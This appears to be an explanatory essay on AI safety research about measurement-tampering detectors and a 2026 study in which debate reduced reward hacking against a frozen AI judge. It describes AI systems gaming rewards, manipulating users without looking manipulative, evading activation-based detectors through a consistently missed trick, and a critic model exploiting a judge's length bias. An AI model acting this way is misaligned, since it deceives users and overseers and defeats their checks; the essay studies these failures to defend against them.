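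One commenter objected that such training teaches an AI to avoid detection as well as tampering, and that a clever enough AI will eventually learn to hide its tampering instead of stopping it. The objection is strongest where there is no sharp line between tampering and good work. For example, helping users and manipulating them both raise user ratings, and many behaviours fall between the two. If a detector penalises answers that look manipulative, training may produce answers that manipulate users without looking manipulative. Another commenter added that an AI would have an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between helping and manipulating.

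The benchmark creators replied that they hope the model's internals differ greatly between getting a good rating by corrupting the report and getting one by doing good work. A fixed detector could then keep telling the two apart, even as the model becomes more capable. The same commenter suggested a different safeguard, training the AI well at the start so that it never tries tampering. The creators considered this fragile because they want reinforcement learning to find creative strategies and doubt that it could do so without also finding ways to tamper.

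Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 on 60 per cent of hard tasks, while tampering always fools the measurements but earns nothing if detected. If a detector misses 5 per cent of all fakes at random, tampering earns 0.05 on average, far less than the 0.6 from honest work. If the same detector misses one particular trick every time, that trick earns 1 and training will favour it, even though the average miss rate on a fixed dataset is the same in both cases. The reply therefore holds only if no such trick exists or training cannot find it.

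The 2023 experiments can't settle this because no system was trying to evade the detectors. The answer may also depend on which model's activations the detector uses. Roger and colleagues propose turning the AI into a measurement predictor, but training would then change the activations the detector depends on. With a separate, frozen predictor, the AI could change only its actions.

Evidence about flawed rewards supports the objection, though it concerns a judge that reads text rather than activations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, using a weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to judge the answers. The rewards kept rising while the answers got worse, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate.

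In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. If the judge's votes gave the solution a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. Debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those other two results.

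The critic was under the same pressure. Without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words.

Neither version, with or without the critic, used correct answers in training. Kenton and colleagues point out that without them, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. A trusted set could help the developer decide, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the trusted problems.
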